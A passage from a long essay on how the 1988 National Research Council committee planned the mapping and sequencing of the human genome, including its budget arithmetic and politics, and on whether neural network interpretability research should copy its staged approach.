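# The 1988 National Research Council plan to map the human genome before sequencing it in bulk, and whether AI interpretability should copy it

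## Genome maps, DNA sequencing and neural network features: the terms needed

In February 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, recommended a special programme to map and eventually sequence all of human DNA. The committee's report, *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), advised starting the maps at once and spending heavily on better sequencing methods, but delaying bulk sequencing, the large-scale sequencing of the whole genome, until the technology had improved. The committee wanted pilot sequencing of limited stretches to begin immediately, and did not ask biologists to finish the maps first.

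Researchers who study the insides of neural networks now face a similar choice. Some want a complete, part-by-part description of a network, but their methods for finding the parts are imperfect. They must decide whether to attempt the full description anyway or wait for better methods. The genome plan looks like a useful precedent, but judging it requires some terms from both fields.

### DNA, genes and the genome

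DNA is a very long molecule with two strands, each a chain of small chemical units called nucleotides, or bases. Biologists write the four kinds of nucleotide as A, G, C and T. A always pairs with T on the opposite strand, and G with C, so anyone who knows one strand can work out the other. Sequencing a piece of DNA means finding the order of its nucleotides.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries instructions, usually for making one protein. Cells read the coding part in groups of three nucleotides, each of which stands for one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Genes vary widely in length. The gene for beta-globin, a component of the haemoglobin in blood, is about 1,500 nucleotides long, while the gene behind Duchenne muscular dystrophy covers more than 2 million. Much of that length is noncoding DNA that interrupts the coding segments, and much more noncoding DNA lies between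 genes. The committee estimated that less than 5 per cent of human DNA codes for protein and that humans had about 100,000 genes, roughly five times today's count.

A genome is all of an organism's DNA. The human genome consists of 24 types of DNA molecule, one for each type of chromosome (22 numbered ones, plus X and Y). These molecules range from about 50 million to 250 million nucleotide pairs in length and together contain about 3 billion. Printing the sequence would take nearly a million pages in a book like the committee's report.

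### Two kinds of map

Genes lie along the chromosomes in almost the same order in everybody, so a genome map is simply a line with landmarks on it. But there are two quite different ways to measure the distance between landmarks.

A physical map gives distances along the DNA molecule itself, ideally in nucleotides. The crudest physical maps used the light and dark bands that stained chromosomes show under a microscope. Geneticists could assign a gene to a band, which narrowed its position to a region of about 10 million nucleotides. Finer maps relied on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular sequence of four to eight nucleotides occurs. A laboratory can work out where the cutting sites are by cutting a piece of DNA and measuring the fragments.

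A genetic linkage map records how often parents pass two landmarks on together. Each of us has two copies of every chromosome, one from each parent. When the body makes a sperm or egg cell, the two copies swap segments, and the cell gets a single chromosome made of parts of both. Landmarks that are close together usually stay together, but a swap is more likely to separate those far apart. Distance on the map is measured in centimorgans. Two landmarks are 1 centimorgan apart if they have a 1 per cent chance of being separated each time a sperm or egg forms.

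The landmarks on a linkage map have to be places where people's DNA differs, since otherwise nobody could tell which copy a child had received. In *The Human Genome Project*, a history of the federal programme's origins, Cook-Deegan put the differences between any two people at very roughly 3 million, most of them without detectable effect. The standard marker of the 1980s was a spot where a restriction enzyme cuts some people's DNA but not others', producing fragments of different lengths.

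With enough markers, a geneticist can look for one that is inherited along with a disease. If affected relatives in a family nearly always carry the same version of a marker, the disease gene probably lies nearby. In 1983 researchers located the gene for Huntington's disease this way, without knowing what the gene did. They could not have found it from a physical map alone, because the disease appears in patients and not in cultured cells. The method requires large families. A centre in Paris supplied its collaborators with DNA from 40 such families, each with both parents, all four grandparents and an average of about eight children.

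Both kinds of map put the landmarks in the same order, but the ratio between their distances varies along the genome. On average, 1 centimorgan is about 1 million nucleotides in humans. The local ratio can be very different because swaps happen more often in some parts of a chromosome than in others, and at different rates in women and men. A region where swaps are rare looks short on a linkage map, even if it contains many nucleotides.

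### Clones, and the difficulty of joining maps up

To map or sequence a piece of DNA, a laboratory needs many identical copies of it, which it makes by cloning. A researcher inserts the piece into a carrier molecule that can replicate inside a bacterium or a yeast cell, and as the cells multiply, they copy the piece along with the carrier. The standard bacterial carriers of the time held 30,000 to 40,000 nucleotides. Newer carriers, called yeast artificial chromosomes, held up to 500,000.

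Cloning a whole genome produces many DNA fragments in no particular order. An ordered clone collection is a set of these fragments whose positions on the chromosome are known. Researchers can work out the order because the fragments start and stop at random places, so neighbours overlap. They cut each clone into smaller pieces with restriction enzymes, treat the resulting pattern as a fingerprint, and use a computer to find clones whose patterns partly match. By 1987 groups had ordered large numbers of clones from yeast, the bacterium *E. coli* and a nematode worm. The matching went fast at first and then slowed, because some stretches of DNA did not clone well, some fingerprints were too coarse to tell similar fragments apart, and closing the remaining gaps was tedious.

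This effort gives researchers the DNA itself along with the map. Researchers looking for the Huntington's gene knew that it lay near the tip of chromosome 4, but seven years of intensive work still had not found it. Cook-Deegan observed that if they had had an ordered collection of clones for that region, they could have studied the DNA directly as soon as they knew the location. The committee also intended the final sequencing of the genome to start from these clones.

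The harder problem was making a map that had both fine detail, which the National Research Council committee called resolution, and long unbroken coverage, which it called connectivity. The committee compared this to mapping the United States using only satellite pictures of several states at a time and local property surveys. The pictures fit together into one map that shows very little detail, while the surveys show a great deal about a few small places. To find where a survey belongs on a picture, the mapmaker has to join surveys together until they cover an area large enough to make out from space, and sooner or later the surveys run out at a lake or a desert.

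For chromosomes, the bands seen under the microscope correspond to the satellite pictures, and the maps of cutting sites correspond to the property surveys. Until shortly before the report, the microscope could resolve nothing finer than about 10 million nucleotides, while maps of cutting sites worked at around 10,000, a thousandfold gap. Even the most extensive site maps of human DNA did not yet span a single band. The committee proposed building maps at a series of scales in between, using new techniques for cutting, separating and cloning much larger fragments. It expected long-range connectivity to be the most difficult part of physical mapping. On this view, the complete sequence is the physical map with the highest possible resolution, and long-range connectivity is hardest to achieve at that resolution.

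### Reading DNA in 1987

The dominant sequencing method came from Frederick Sanger's group in Cambridge, England, which published it in 1977. An enzyme copies the unknown piece of DNA, always from the same starting point, and the method interrupts the copying at known letters. The reaction mixture contains the four normal nucleotides plus a small amount of an altered A. When the enzyme adds the altered A, that chain stops growing. Many chains grow at once, so some stop at each A in the sequence. Separate reactions do the same for G, C and T. An electric field then pulls the chains through a gel, where shorter ones travel faster, and the gel can separate chains that differ in length by a single nucleotide. Suppose the new strand begins CATTAG. The A reaction yields chains of 2 and 5 nucleotides, the T reaction 3 and 4, the C reaction 1 and the G reaction 6, and a technician reads the order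 from the lengths. In 1987 a gel could resolve no more than 250 to 500 nucleotides at a time, so anything longer had to come from many short readings. Laboratories broke a large clone into small overlapping ones, read each of these, and joined the readings where their ends matched. If the small pieces were random, a laboratory had to read each part of the sequence about ten times to connect everything; if it first worked out where each piece belonged, about three times was enough. Human DNA contains many near-identical sequences, called repeats, so readings with matching ends may come from different places. Knowing which large clone a reading came from helps a good deal, because the match then only has to be unique within that clone.

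By 1987, biologists had made little progress in mapping and sequencing the 3 billion nucleotides of the human genome. A linkage map of the whole genome had just appeared, with an average resolution of about 10 centimorgans, or roughly 10 million nucleotides. The committee wanted 1 centimorgan. The longest complete physical map was that of *E. coli*, whose single chromosome has 4.7 million nucleotides, 1/640 of the human genome. *E. coli* was also easier to map, because biologists had studied it intensively for forty years and knew the positions of about 1,000 of its genes. A human region of the same size contained, on average, one known gene. The longest continuous stretch of human DNA that anyone had sequenced was 150,000 nucleotides around the growth hormone gene, or 0.005 per cent of the genome. A skilled worker could produce between 50,000 and 100,000 finished nucleotides a year, at a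 dollar or two each.

### Neural networks and their features

A neural network is a large calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. It is made of units called neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, replaces a negative total with zero, and passes the answer on. The weights are the network's main parameters. Training sets them automatically, adjusting millions or billions of them step by step until the outputs improve. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input, so it changes with the input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

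Anyone with a copy of a network can look up all of these numbers, whereas the geneticists of 1988 had no such access to the whole genome sequence. But the numbers explain very little of the network's behaviour. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a 2023 summary from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. Here, interpretability means trying to explain that behaviour by the network's internal parts.

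The usual candidate for a part is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the colour red or a dog's snout in a picture. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define. They did not want to count every function of the input as a feature, or to restrict features to concepts that humans already understand. They settled, loosely, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. In existing networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

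One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two neurons that must store three colours. Red is the pair of activations (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). Drawn as arrows, the three have equal length and are evenly spaced around a circle. A mixture is stored as the sum of its colours, each multiplied by its strength. Each colour is read back by measuring how far the stored point lies along its arrow, with negative readings counted as zero. Pure red gives readings of 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so only red is recovered. Red and green together, both at full strength, give 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the right two colours are recovered, but at half strength. A salmon pink with full red and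 two-thirds each of green and blue is stored at (1/3, 0), the same point as a dark red of strength 1/3, so no method of reading can tell them apart. The scheme therefore works only if no more than two colours are ever present at once. The first neuron's activation depends on all three colours, so anyone who studied that neuron alone would find it polysemantic.

The same method works on a larger scale. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a layer of *d* neurons can hold more than *d* features and still indicate correctly which ones are present, provided that the features' directions are well spread and the number present at once is at most on the order of √*d*. More features can be present at once if the layer only has to handle typical inputs rather than the worst case. The proof shows that such storage is possible. To see whether networks learn it, Elhage and colleagues trained very small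 networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

If it does carry over, the neurons are the wrong parts list, and finding the right one requires a decomposition method. Such a method splits a network's activations or parameters into parts that people can understand separately. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary.

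Several groups now doubt that language models need this treatment. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open model have one main job, when positive and negative activations are taken separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92 per cent of the neuron activations they studied in another model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and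 colleagues (2026) reported that explanations built from neurons need as few units as those built with sparse autoencoders.

I don't think the matter is settled, partly because "small" is relative. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent allowance to 23 open models. The number of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose with model size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of those neurons were readable on its own, the list would still be a very long explanation of one token.

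A complete characterization of a network would list all of its parts and their interactions, accurately enough to account for its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued something close to this. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described the team's historic aim as a full understanding of the mechanisms through interpretable components and their interactions, and reported that over the past year the team had moved towards work with nearer uses in safety. In the comparison with the genome, the complete characterization corresponds to the full sequence of 3 billion nucleotides, still unachieved in 1988, and decomposition methods correspond to sequencing technology. The comparison is loose in at least one way, because interpretability researchers do not yet agree on the basic units of a network, whereas biologists in 1988 agreed on those of DNA. We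 need to set out the genome record before judging whether the comparison is close enough for the 1988 plan to carry over.

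## How a divided committee reached agreement, 1986 to 1988

When the committee that wrote the 1988 report began work, some members wanted to sequence the human genome as fast as possible, and others doubted that anyone should try. Fourteen months later, those who remained all backed a plan to start mapping at once and put off bulk sequencing. Why they agreed matters to anyone who wants to copy the plan. Their agreement is some evidence that the plan was right if technical evidence persuaded the sceptics, but much weaker evidence if the plan simply gave each faction enough of what it wanted.

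### Gilbert, the sceptics and the Department of Energy

Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz, held the first meeting on the subject in May 1985. According to Cook-Deegan, the experts there agreed that a linkage map, an ordered clone collection and the capacity for large-scale sequencing were worth pursuing, and that early work on sequencing should aim at faster and cheaper methods. One of the experts was the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert, who had shared a Nobel prize with Sanger and invented a rival method of sequencing DNA. He became the leading advocate of sequencing the whole genome quickly.

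On 3 June 1986, at an evening session of a conference at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, Gilbert estimated how long sequencing the human genome would take and what it would cost. *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of Cook-Deegan's book *The Gene Wars* (1994), describes the session. DNA sequence was then accumulating at about 2 million nucleotides a year, so the genome's 3 billion would take more than a thousand years. Gilbert thought that ordinary progress might cut this to a hundred, and that a dedicated effort of 30,000 person-years would be far quicker. At a dollar per nucleotide, the sequence would cost about $3 billion.

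The figure caused an uproar because many in the audience saw it as a threat to their own research funding. David Botstein, a geneticist who had helped devise linkage mapping with DNA markers, warned that the project would "indenture" scientists, especially young ones, to something like the Space Shuttle. If Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West this way, a millimetre at a time, he joked, they would still be somewhere in North Dakota. Still, he suggested that biologists might accept the goal of sequencing the genome, provided they kept the power to decide what was important.

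Gilbert replied that Botstein was basically right. He proposed to sequence the 1 per cent of the genome with known functions first, then the next 10 per cent, then the rest, with equal resources for each phase. Each phase would cover roughly ten times as much of the genome as the one before, so even Gilbert's programme relied on the cost per nucleotide falling about tenfold from one phase to the next.

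David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who directed the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, said that summer that he shivered at the thought of the project. Time's *The Gene Hunt* (1989) lists him among those who feared that it would take so much money and talent that smaller projects would dwindle, as had happened with the shuttle in the space programme. He also doubted the technology. Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* reports that he estimated the sequence would take 100 years, the same figure that Gilbert had given for making no special effort. Robert Weinberg, a cancer researcher at the same institute, expected the sequence to reveal very little for its cost, because so little human DNA codes for protein.

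Much of this anger was aimed at the Department of Energy, which had announced its own genome initiative. Biologists were surprised, since the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for most of their research. But the department had long studied the genetic damage that radiation causes, and it had large national laboratories in need of new work. Many critics mistook its initiative for a crash sequencing programme. The planning memo that Charles DeLisi, the head of its health research office, wrote in May 1986 had two phases. The first was five or six years of physical mapping, along with work on automated sequencing and computer analysis. The second, sequencing the mapped clones, would go ahead only if the first succeeded. DeLisi's plan had very little about linkage maps or the genomes of other organisms, and Cook-Deegan thinks these omissions caused a split between the department and much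 of the biomedical research community.

### Staging before the committee met

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a very rich charity that already funded linkage mapping, brought the factions together at a public forum on 23 July 1986. *The Odd Legacy of Howard Hughes*, another chapter of *The Gene Wars*, calls the forum a turning point. Leroy Hood of the California Institute of Technology, whose laboratory had developed an automated sequencing machine, told the forum that massive sequencing was premature. Walter Bodmer, the British geneticist chairing the forum, interrupted the Department of Energy's speaker to complain that the department had ignored linkage maps.

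The discussion produced a two-phase plan. Phase I would cover linkage maps, physical maps, and better technology for sequencing and computer analysis. Phase II would be sequencing, starting with genes and other regions of interest. How much to sequence, and whether to cover the whole genome, would depend on a reassessment during Phase I. Gilbert guessed that Phase I would last about five years and Phase II a decade, and he added a third phase to work out what the genes do.

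Two weeks later, a board of the National Research Council met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. It supported physical mapping, explicitly declined to support a massive sequencing programme, and asked its staff to propose a study, which became the 1988 report. The committee therefore inherited its central idea, staging, from the board. Staging means postponing the most expensive part of a project until a stated condition is met, while funding the work that should meet it.

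The Department of Energy's scientific advisers put the work in the same order while the committee was still meeting. Their *Report on the Human Genome Initiative* (1987), by a panel of 14 scientists, made a physical map and better technology the goals for the first five to seven years and the full sequence the long-term goal. The reason was cost. At the commercial price of $1 a nucleotide, reading both strands of the genome, or 6 billion nucleotides, would cost $6 billion. The panel expected machines that Japanese companies were developing to lower the price to 17 cents a nucleotide, or $1 billion in total, and further automation to lower it to 1 cent, or $60 million. These figures excluded the cost of isolating the DNA fragments and putting them in order. The panel estimated that developing all the necessary technology would cost about $500 million, far less than sequencing the genome at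 the current price.

The panel therefore wanted the first five years spent on mapping, developing technology and sequencing selected regions. By the end of 1995, after spending about $1 billion, the country should have a complete map, one essentially complete chromosome sequence, and the capacity to sequence 10 million nucleotides a day. At that rate, sequencing both strands of the whole genome would take 600 days. The panel thought that some long repetitive stretches might not need detailed sequencing.

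This is not independent support for the committee's plan, because Hood and Charles Cantor, an expert on physical mapping, sat on both bodies.

### The committee at work

The National Research Council chose Bruce Alberts, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco, to chair the study. The year before, Alberts had published an editorial in *Cell* arguing that in biology, small science is good science. He had taken no position on the genome project, and biologists would see him as neutral or inclined to oppose it. The choice was risky for the project's supporters because a negative report would probably have delayed the project by several years.

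The other members included Gilbert, the strongest advocate, and Botstein and Shirley Tilghman, who were known sceptics. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wanted a genome project but not the Department of Energy's. Hood and Cantor knew the technology. Victor McKusick and two others represented human genetics, and Sydney Brenner represented the British groups that were already mapping and sequencing.

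Alberts and the study's director, John Burris, decided to establish the technical facts before anyone discussed policy or money. After a first meeting in December 1986, at which government agencies described their programmes, the committee spent January on briefings from people who did the work. One of them was Maynard Olson of Washington University in St Louis, who had spent years making a physical map of the yeast genome. Olson (2017) recalls being terrified of the audience in *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine*, an introduction to a new edition of the report. He told the members that laboratories were making real progress in handling larger pieces of DNA, but that the plan for a human sequence was still far beyond what anyone could do.

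In February 1987 Gilbert announced that he would found a company, the Genome Corporation, to map and sequence the genome privately. He resigned from the committee to avoid a conflict of interest. Several members had found Gilbert's advocacy so forceful that it provoked a backlash. With him gone, the sceptics could help to redesign the project without appearing to give in to him. Olson says Burris then telephoned to ask him to take the empty place. *The Gene Wars* puts Olson's appointment just before Gilbert's resignation, but Cook-Deegan's earlier history puts it after, as Olson does. Alberts later called the appointment his own major contribution to the committee.

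Olson and Tilghman had both sequenced DNA at the bench, which few of their senior colleagues had done. During one coffee break, the members tried to work out which of them had ever sequenced a thousand nucleotides. Olson and Tilghman clearly had. Botstein claimed he had too, citing a paper on a yeast gene 1,170 nucleotides long, but the paper had two other authors. The committee was planning to sequence billions of nucleotides of unmapped DNA, and its members had together sequenced a few thousand nucleotides of very well-mapped DNA. In Olson's account, he, Tilghman and Botstein kept reminding the others of such facts.

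Olson also shaped the report in two ways. He pointed out that a physical map needs enough linkage markers to orient it, which gave the two kinds of mapper a reason to work together. He also suggested that a project should count as genome research if it promised a three- to tenfold improvement in some measure of scale, such as the size of the DNA region it could handle, the resolution of a map, or the speed, cost or accuracy of the work. A group that could clone pieces of 40,000 nucleotides, for instance, might propose to clone pieces of 120,000 to 400,000. This test addressed Botstein's fear of mindless production work by requiring projects to extend what laboratories could do. Cook-Deegan writes that redefining the project had converted the sceptics by the end of the March meeting.

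### Where $200 million a year came from

Botstein led a small group that drew up budgets of $50 million, $100 million and $200 million a year. The project would finish in 2025 on the smallest budget and in 2000 on the largest, which Botstein named the "crash program". Counting from 1988, the smallest would have cost about $1.9 billion in total and the largest about $2.4 billion. Watson objected that people who want to seem reasonable choose the middle option, and he added a fourth budget, called the "crash crash", of $500 million a year.

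The members then spoke in turn. In the first round, all of them supported a dedicated programme but did not settle on a figure. In the second, they converged on about $200 million a year, and the committee eventually recommended that amount for 15 years.

Olson remembers the decisive argument differently. He recalls Watson saying that a budget above $200 million a year would be an easy target in the annual reviews, and that with anything less there would be nothing in Illinois. Watson meant that a smaller budget would go to a few states with strong research centres, and the project needed support in Congress from many more. Watson also chose the 15-year schedule, because critics would soon call a ten-year project late and government agencies did not plan 20 years ahead. The total came to $3 billion, which people took to mean a dollar for each nucleotide. Olson says the committee had no idea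 what sequencing a nucleotide would cost, since it was counting on technology that nobody had yet invented.

In Cook-Deegan's less political account, the estimates also depended mainly on how many people and laboratories each budget could support. The Department of Energy's panel had been discussing $20 million to $40 million a year when Hood arrived late with estimates of $200 million to $300 million. After a shocked silence, the panel settled on $200 million. Cook-Deegan notes that the people making these estimates were few and talked to one another constantly. The figure is best read as a judgement of how large a programme biologists could use and Congress would accept.

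### Reception

While the committee was still meeting, the council of the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology issued a policy statement with Alberts's help. The council recommended linkage and physical mapping, but wrote that a massive effort to sequence the entire genome "cannot be adequately justified at the present time". It opposed giving the work to one or a few large centres and insisted on protecting ordinary peer-reviewed research. The statement was aimed at Gilbert's proposal and a possible takeover by the Department of Energy.

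The committee released its own report on 11 February 1988. Many headlines led with the budget, and some of the coverage left out the plan to map the genome before sequencing it in bulk. The Scientist's *NAS Report* ran under the headline "Full Speed Ahead On Human Gene Sequencing". An editor's note added that Baltimore had warned about the project in part of a keynote speech that month.

Baltimore nevertheless chaired the 29 February meeting where NIH's advisers planned its genome programme, and their recommendations closely followed the committee's. In March, the congressman in charge of NIH's budget asked the agency's director how a request for $28 million fitted with the $200 million in the report. By 1989, according to Time, Baltimore approved of how the project had developed. Botstein still wanted to watch its growth and "slap it down if it becomes a monster".

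Some scientists outside the committee still opposed the project after the report. In *The Case Against Gene Sequencing*, Weinberg wrote that opponents were quieter in public than supporters because many thought it foolhardy to argue against a project that promised so much data. In 1990 Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to researchers across the country urging them to protest. He and the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis testified against the project in the Senate that July. Davis argued that individual researchers, working as they always had, would map and sequence the genome anyway.

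### Persuasion or redefinition

The main evidence that members were persuaded is the technical briefings, which made the later arguments about policy somewhat less heated. There is slight support in the one question the committee never studied properly, which was who should run the project. The members held no meeting on it and tried to settle it in last-minute telephone calls. They recommended a single lead agency without naming one, and Congress ignored the advice. Perhaps a few briefings would have helped, but the members also distrusted both candidates, NIH and the Department of Energy, and more facts might not have changed that.

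The dates make it less likely that persuasion produced the agreement. The Hughes forum had sketched the two phases in July 1986, and the Woods Hole board had separated mapping from massive sequencing in August, months before the committee heard its first technical briefing in January 1987. The sceptics also gave up very little. Botstein had said in June 1986 that biologists might accept the goal if they kept control of priorities, and the final plan let them keep it. Alberts helped write the biochemists' statement and chaired the committee in the same year without contradicting himself, since neither the statement nor the committee's plan supported bulk sequencing with the methods of 1987.

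Olson thinks no single argument changed the members' minds, but much of what he lists is diplomacy. The committee asked for a "special effort", a phrase nobody could object to, and avoided "big project" and "crash program". It promised no cures. Its plan included bacteria, yeast, fruit flies and nematodes, which brought in biologists who worked on them. Olson believes the technical details of such a report are essential but have less influence than its overall message, which is largely determined by diplomacy and politics.

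The project's first advocates disagreed about the redefinition. *Early Skirmishes* records that Gilbert considered it a step backward and that Sinsheimer thought the maps had been added to the agenda mainly to win political support. Renato Dulbecco, a Nobel laureate who had proposed in the journal *Science* that the genome be sequenced, saw a normal scientific adjustment to realistic goals. DeLisi felt that things were going more or less as he had expected.

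The committee probably agreed mostly because the project had been redefined, so its unanimity is poor evidence that doing the work in stages was correct. The new plan still had a sound scientific reason behind it, because maps would be useful even if the complete sequence proved not to be worth its cost, and the project could return to the sequence if that proved to be the most important part.

The compromise also depended on a factual judgement about technology, because staging made sense only if existing methods would fail and better ones were likely to arrive in time. Olson remembers members arguing both that the job was too hard, which made a special effort premature, and that it was so easy that no special effort was needed. Olson, who knew the methods better than most of the committee, was sure that scaling up the technology of 1987 would fail. But so many people were working on improvements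 that he expected much better methods by the time large-scale work began. He dictated a statement to this effect to Burris over the telephone, and it went word for word into the report's second recommendation: the needed capabilities did not yet exist, but "the broad outlines of how they could be developed are clear".

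## What the 1988 report recommended, and the arithmetic behind it

The 1988 plan delayed bulk sequencing until the technology improved, not until the maps were finished, and the committee wanted a good deal of other sequencing to begin at once. The usual summary of the plan, "map first, sequence later", is therefore only half right.

### Three options

The National Research Council committee considered three ways to get the sequence. The first was to start large-scale sequencing immediately with existing methods, in one or a few large centres, perhaps under a new institute whose only goal would be to finish as quickly as possible. The second was to pay for better methods of cloning, sequencing and data analysis, and to test them in pilot projects of about 1 million nucleotides a year. The third was to make no special effort and let ordinary research produce the sequence bit by bit. The committee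 thought this would not produce the complete sequence within 20 years, if ever.

The committee chose the pilots. It rejected the option of making no special effort because it thought medicine and biology would benefit too much from the sequence to wait that long. This was the most disputed judgement in the report, and the committee answered three objections to it.

The first objection was that, since so little human DNA codes for protein, only the coding parts should be sequenced. Cells make working copies of their active genes with the noncoding interruptions removed, and laboratories can turn these copies back into DNA, called cDNA. The committee agreed that sequencing cDNA was cheaper with the methods of 1987, and expected most human sequencing in the near future to be of this kind. But it thought that by the time anyone sequenced on a massive scale, reading everything would cost less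 than separating out the genes first. The committee was assuming advances in technology that the plan itself was supposed to produce.

The committee's better reply was that noncoding DNA contains things worth finding that a catalogue of cDNA would miss. For example, two researchers had compared 3,500 nucleotides of DNA that controls one gene in two species of fruit fly. They found more than 50 short blocks that had stayed unchanged as the species evolved, most of them probably places where proteins attach to switch the gene on or off.

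Critics also said that biologists could not use so much sequence, since the functions of most genes would remain unknown for decades. The committee accepted that premise but thought the sequence would still be useful as a dictionary. For example, someone who discovered an interesting protein in yeast could look up its likely human relatives the same day. Finally, critics objected that the project would take money from other research, so the committee asked for new money.

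The committee chose to run pilots rather than start sequencing at once solely because of cost and speed. It had no scientific objection to sequencing early, and by its own reasoning it would have favoured starting if sequencing had been cheap in 1988.

### What was to start, what was to wait

The committee wanted both linkage and physical mapping to start immediately and at full scale. The linkage map mainly needed more of the work already under way, and the committee expected it to take about five years and cost about $40 million. It expected several types of physical map to take a similar time, and the ordered clone collection to take up to ten years. It also wanted immediate work on new technology and on pilot projects that would each aim to sequence about 1 million continuous nucleotides, nearly seven times the longest stretch of human DNA sequenced by then.

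The committee also wanted several small genomes sequenced early in the project: yeast (0.5 per cent the size of the human genome), a nematode worm (2 per cent) and a fruit fly (3 per cent). Together these come to about 165 million nucleotides, whereas the main public databases in 1987 held 15 million from all living things. So the plan postponed bulk sequencing of human DNA but still called for sequencing on a scale that nobody had attempted.

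The committee also recommended delaying large production centres. It preferred about ten medium-sized centres, each combining several research groups, along with many small laboratories. It thought they would compete and funders could then give more money to the most successful.

The committee recommended grants for projects that might improve the scale or efficiency of the work by a factor of five to ten, a slightly stricter test than Olson had suggested. An attempt to sequence a million continuous nucleotides might qualify. The committee thought ordinary research grants should instead fund work such as isolating one interesting gene of 10,000 nucleotides by standard methods.

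The committee said that bulk sequencing of the human genome should wait until the technology had been developed and an adequate procedure for quality control was in place. It did not require the maps to be finished first. Its chapter on mapping recommended against "a centrally imposed plan to proceed from lower to higher resolution", such as one that would finish the whole physical map before any pilot sequencing began. The committee wanted researchers to press ahead with detailed work on whatever regions interested them.

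The DNA to be sequenced would come from the ordered clones, and the committee thought systematic sequencing of a region would be impossible to organise without a precise map of it. In principle, though, sequencing of a large block could begin as soon as the clones covered any continuous part of a chromosome, even if the maps of other regions still had gaps.

So "map first, sequence later" makes the plan sound more rigid than it was, while the "full speed ahead" headline in The Scientist makes it sound less rigid than it was.

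### The cost of sequencing with 1987 methods

The committee based its case for delay on a calculation of cost. It divided the yearly cost of a laboratory worker, about $100,000 including salary, supplies and overheads, by the worker's yearly output of 50,000 to 100,000 nucleotides, which gave a price of $1 to $2 a nucleotide. At the faster rate, sequencing the whole genome would take 30,000 person-years and cost $3 billion, which matches Gilbert's estimate in *Early Skirmishes*.

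This estimate was optimistic because nobody had yet sustained a rate of 100,000 nucleotides a year. At the slower rate, the work and the cost both double. Including the genomes of other species, which the committee considered essential for understanding the human one, also doubles the work and the cost at either rate.

The report appears to overstate the number of gel readings needed to sequence the human genome. The committee wrote that it would take hundreds of millions if each part had to be read three times. But reading the genome three times means reading 9 billion nucleotides, which would take 18 million to 36 million gel readings at 250 to 500 nucleotides each. The error does not affect the cost estimate, which the committee based on the output of whole laboratories.

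The committee planned for a staff of about 1,200. At the best 1987 rate, they would have needed 25 years to sequence the human genome, even if all of them had done nothing else. In the 15 years the committee proposed, they would have sequenced 60 per cent of it and produced no maps, no work on other organisms and no new technology.

### What the $3 billion was for

The proposed budget of $200 million a year for 15 years also came to $3 billion, but the report's breakdown of it supports Olson's account that this was not a price per nucleotide. Salaries and research costs for the 1,200 staff would take $120 million of the annual budget, and buildings and equipment about $55 million. The remaining $25 million would pay for a data centre, a central store of clones, quality control and a scientific advisory board. The staff would make the maps, develop the technology and study the other organisms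 as well as sequence human DNA. Spending would reach $200 million only in the third year, so the actual total would be a little under $3 billion.

The committee divided the 15 years into three five-year periods. In the second and third periods, laboratories were to take on mapping and sequencing five times as demanding as in the period before, at the same cost. That requires two successive fivefold improvements, or 25-fold in all. The committee called this ambitious. It did not derive the factor of five from the expected performance of any particular machine.

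If the improvements applied fully to sequencing, work that cost a dollar in the first period would cost 20 cents in the second and 4 cents in the third. The committee did not state these prices, but they follow from its figures. At 4 cents a nucleotide, the human sequence would cost about $120 million, or 4 per cent of the total budget.

The report's main numerical target was a capacity of 1 billion nucleotides a year by 2000, shared among a modest number of centres. At that rate, sequencing the 3 billion nucleotides of the human genome would take three years. The target was well below the 10 million nucleotides a day (about 3.7 billion a year) that the Department of Energy's advisers had wanted by the end of 1995, but still about 140 times the rate at which the public databases were growing in 1987.

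The plan could meet this target on schedule and within budget only if both fivefold improvements in methods arrived roughly on time. With the methods of 1987, sequencing 1 billion nucleotides a year would have required 10,000 workers. One fivefold improvement would have reduced that to 2,000, still more than the project's entire staff. A second would have reduced it to 400, a third of the staff, leaving enough people for everything else. Two twofold improvements would have reduced it only to 2,500.

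### How cheap, and how accurate?

The committee never said how cheap sequencing had to become before bulk work should start. It required that the technology be "developed", and made the decision depend on how fast new methods appeared. The closest thing to a threshold is the price implied by the schedule, about 4 cents by the last five years. The plan did not cover what a funding agency should do if the price stuck at 30 cents, or if it fell to 10 cents early.

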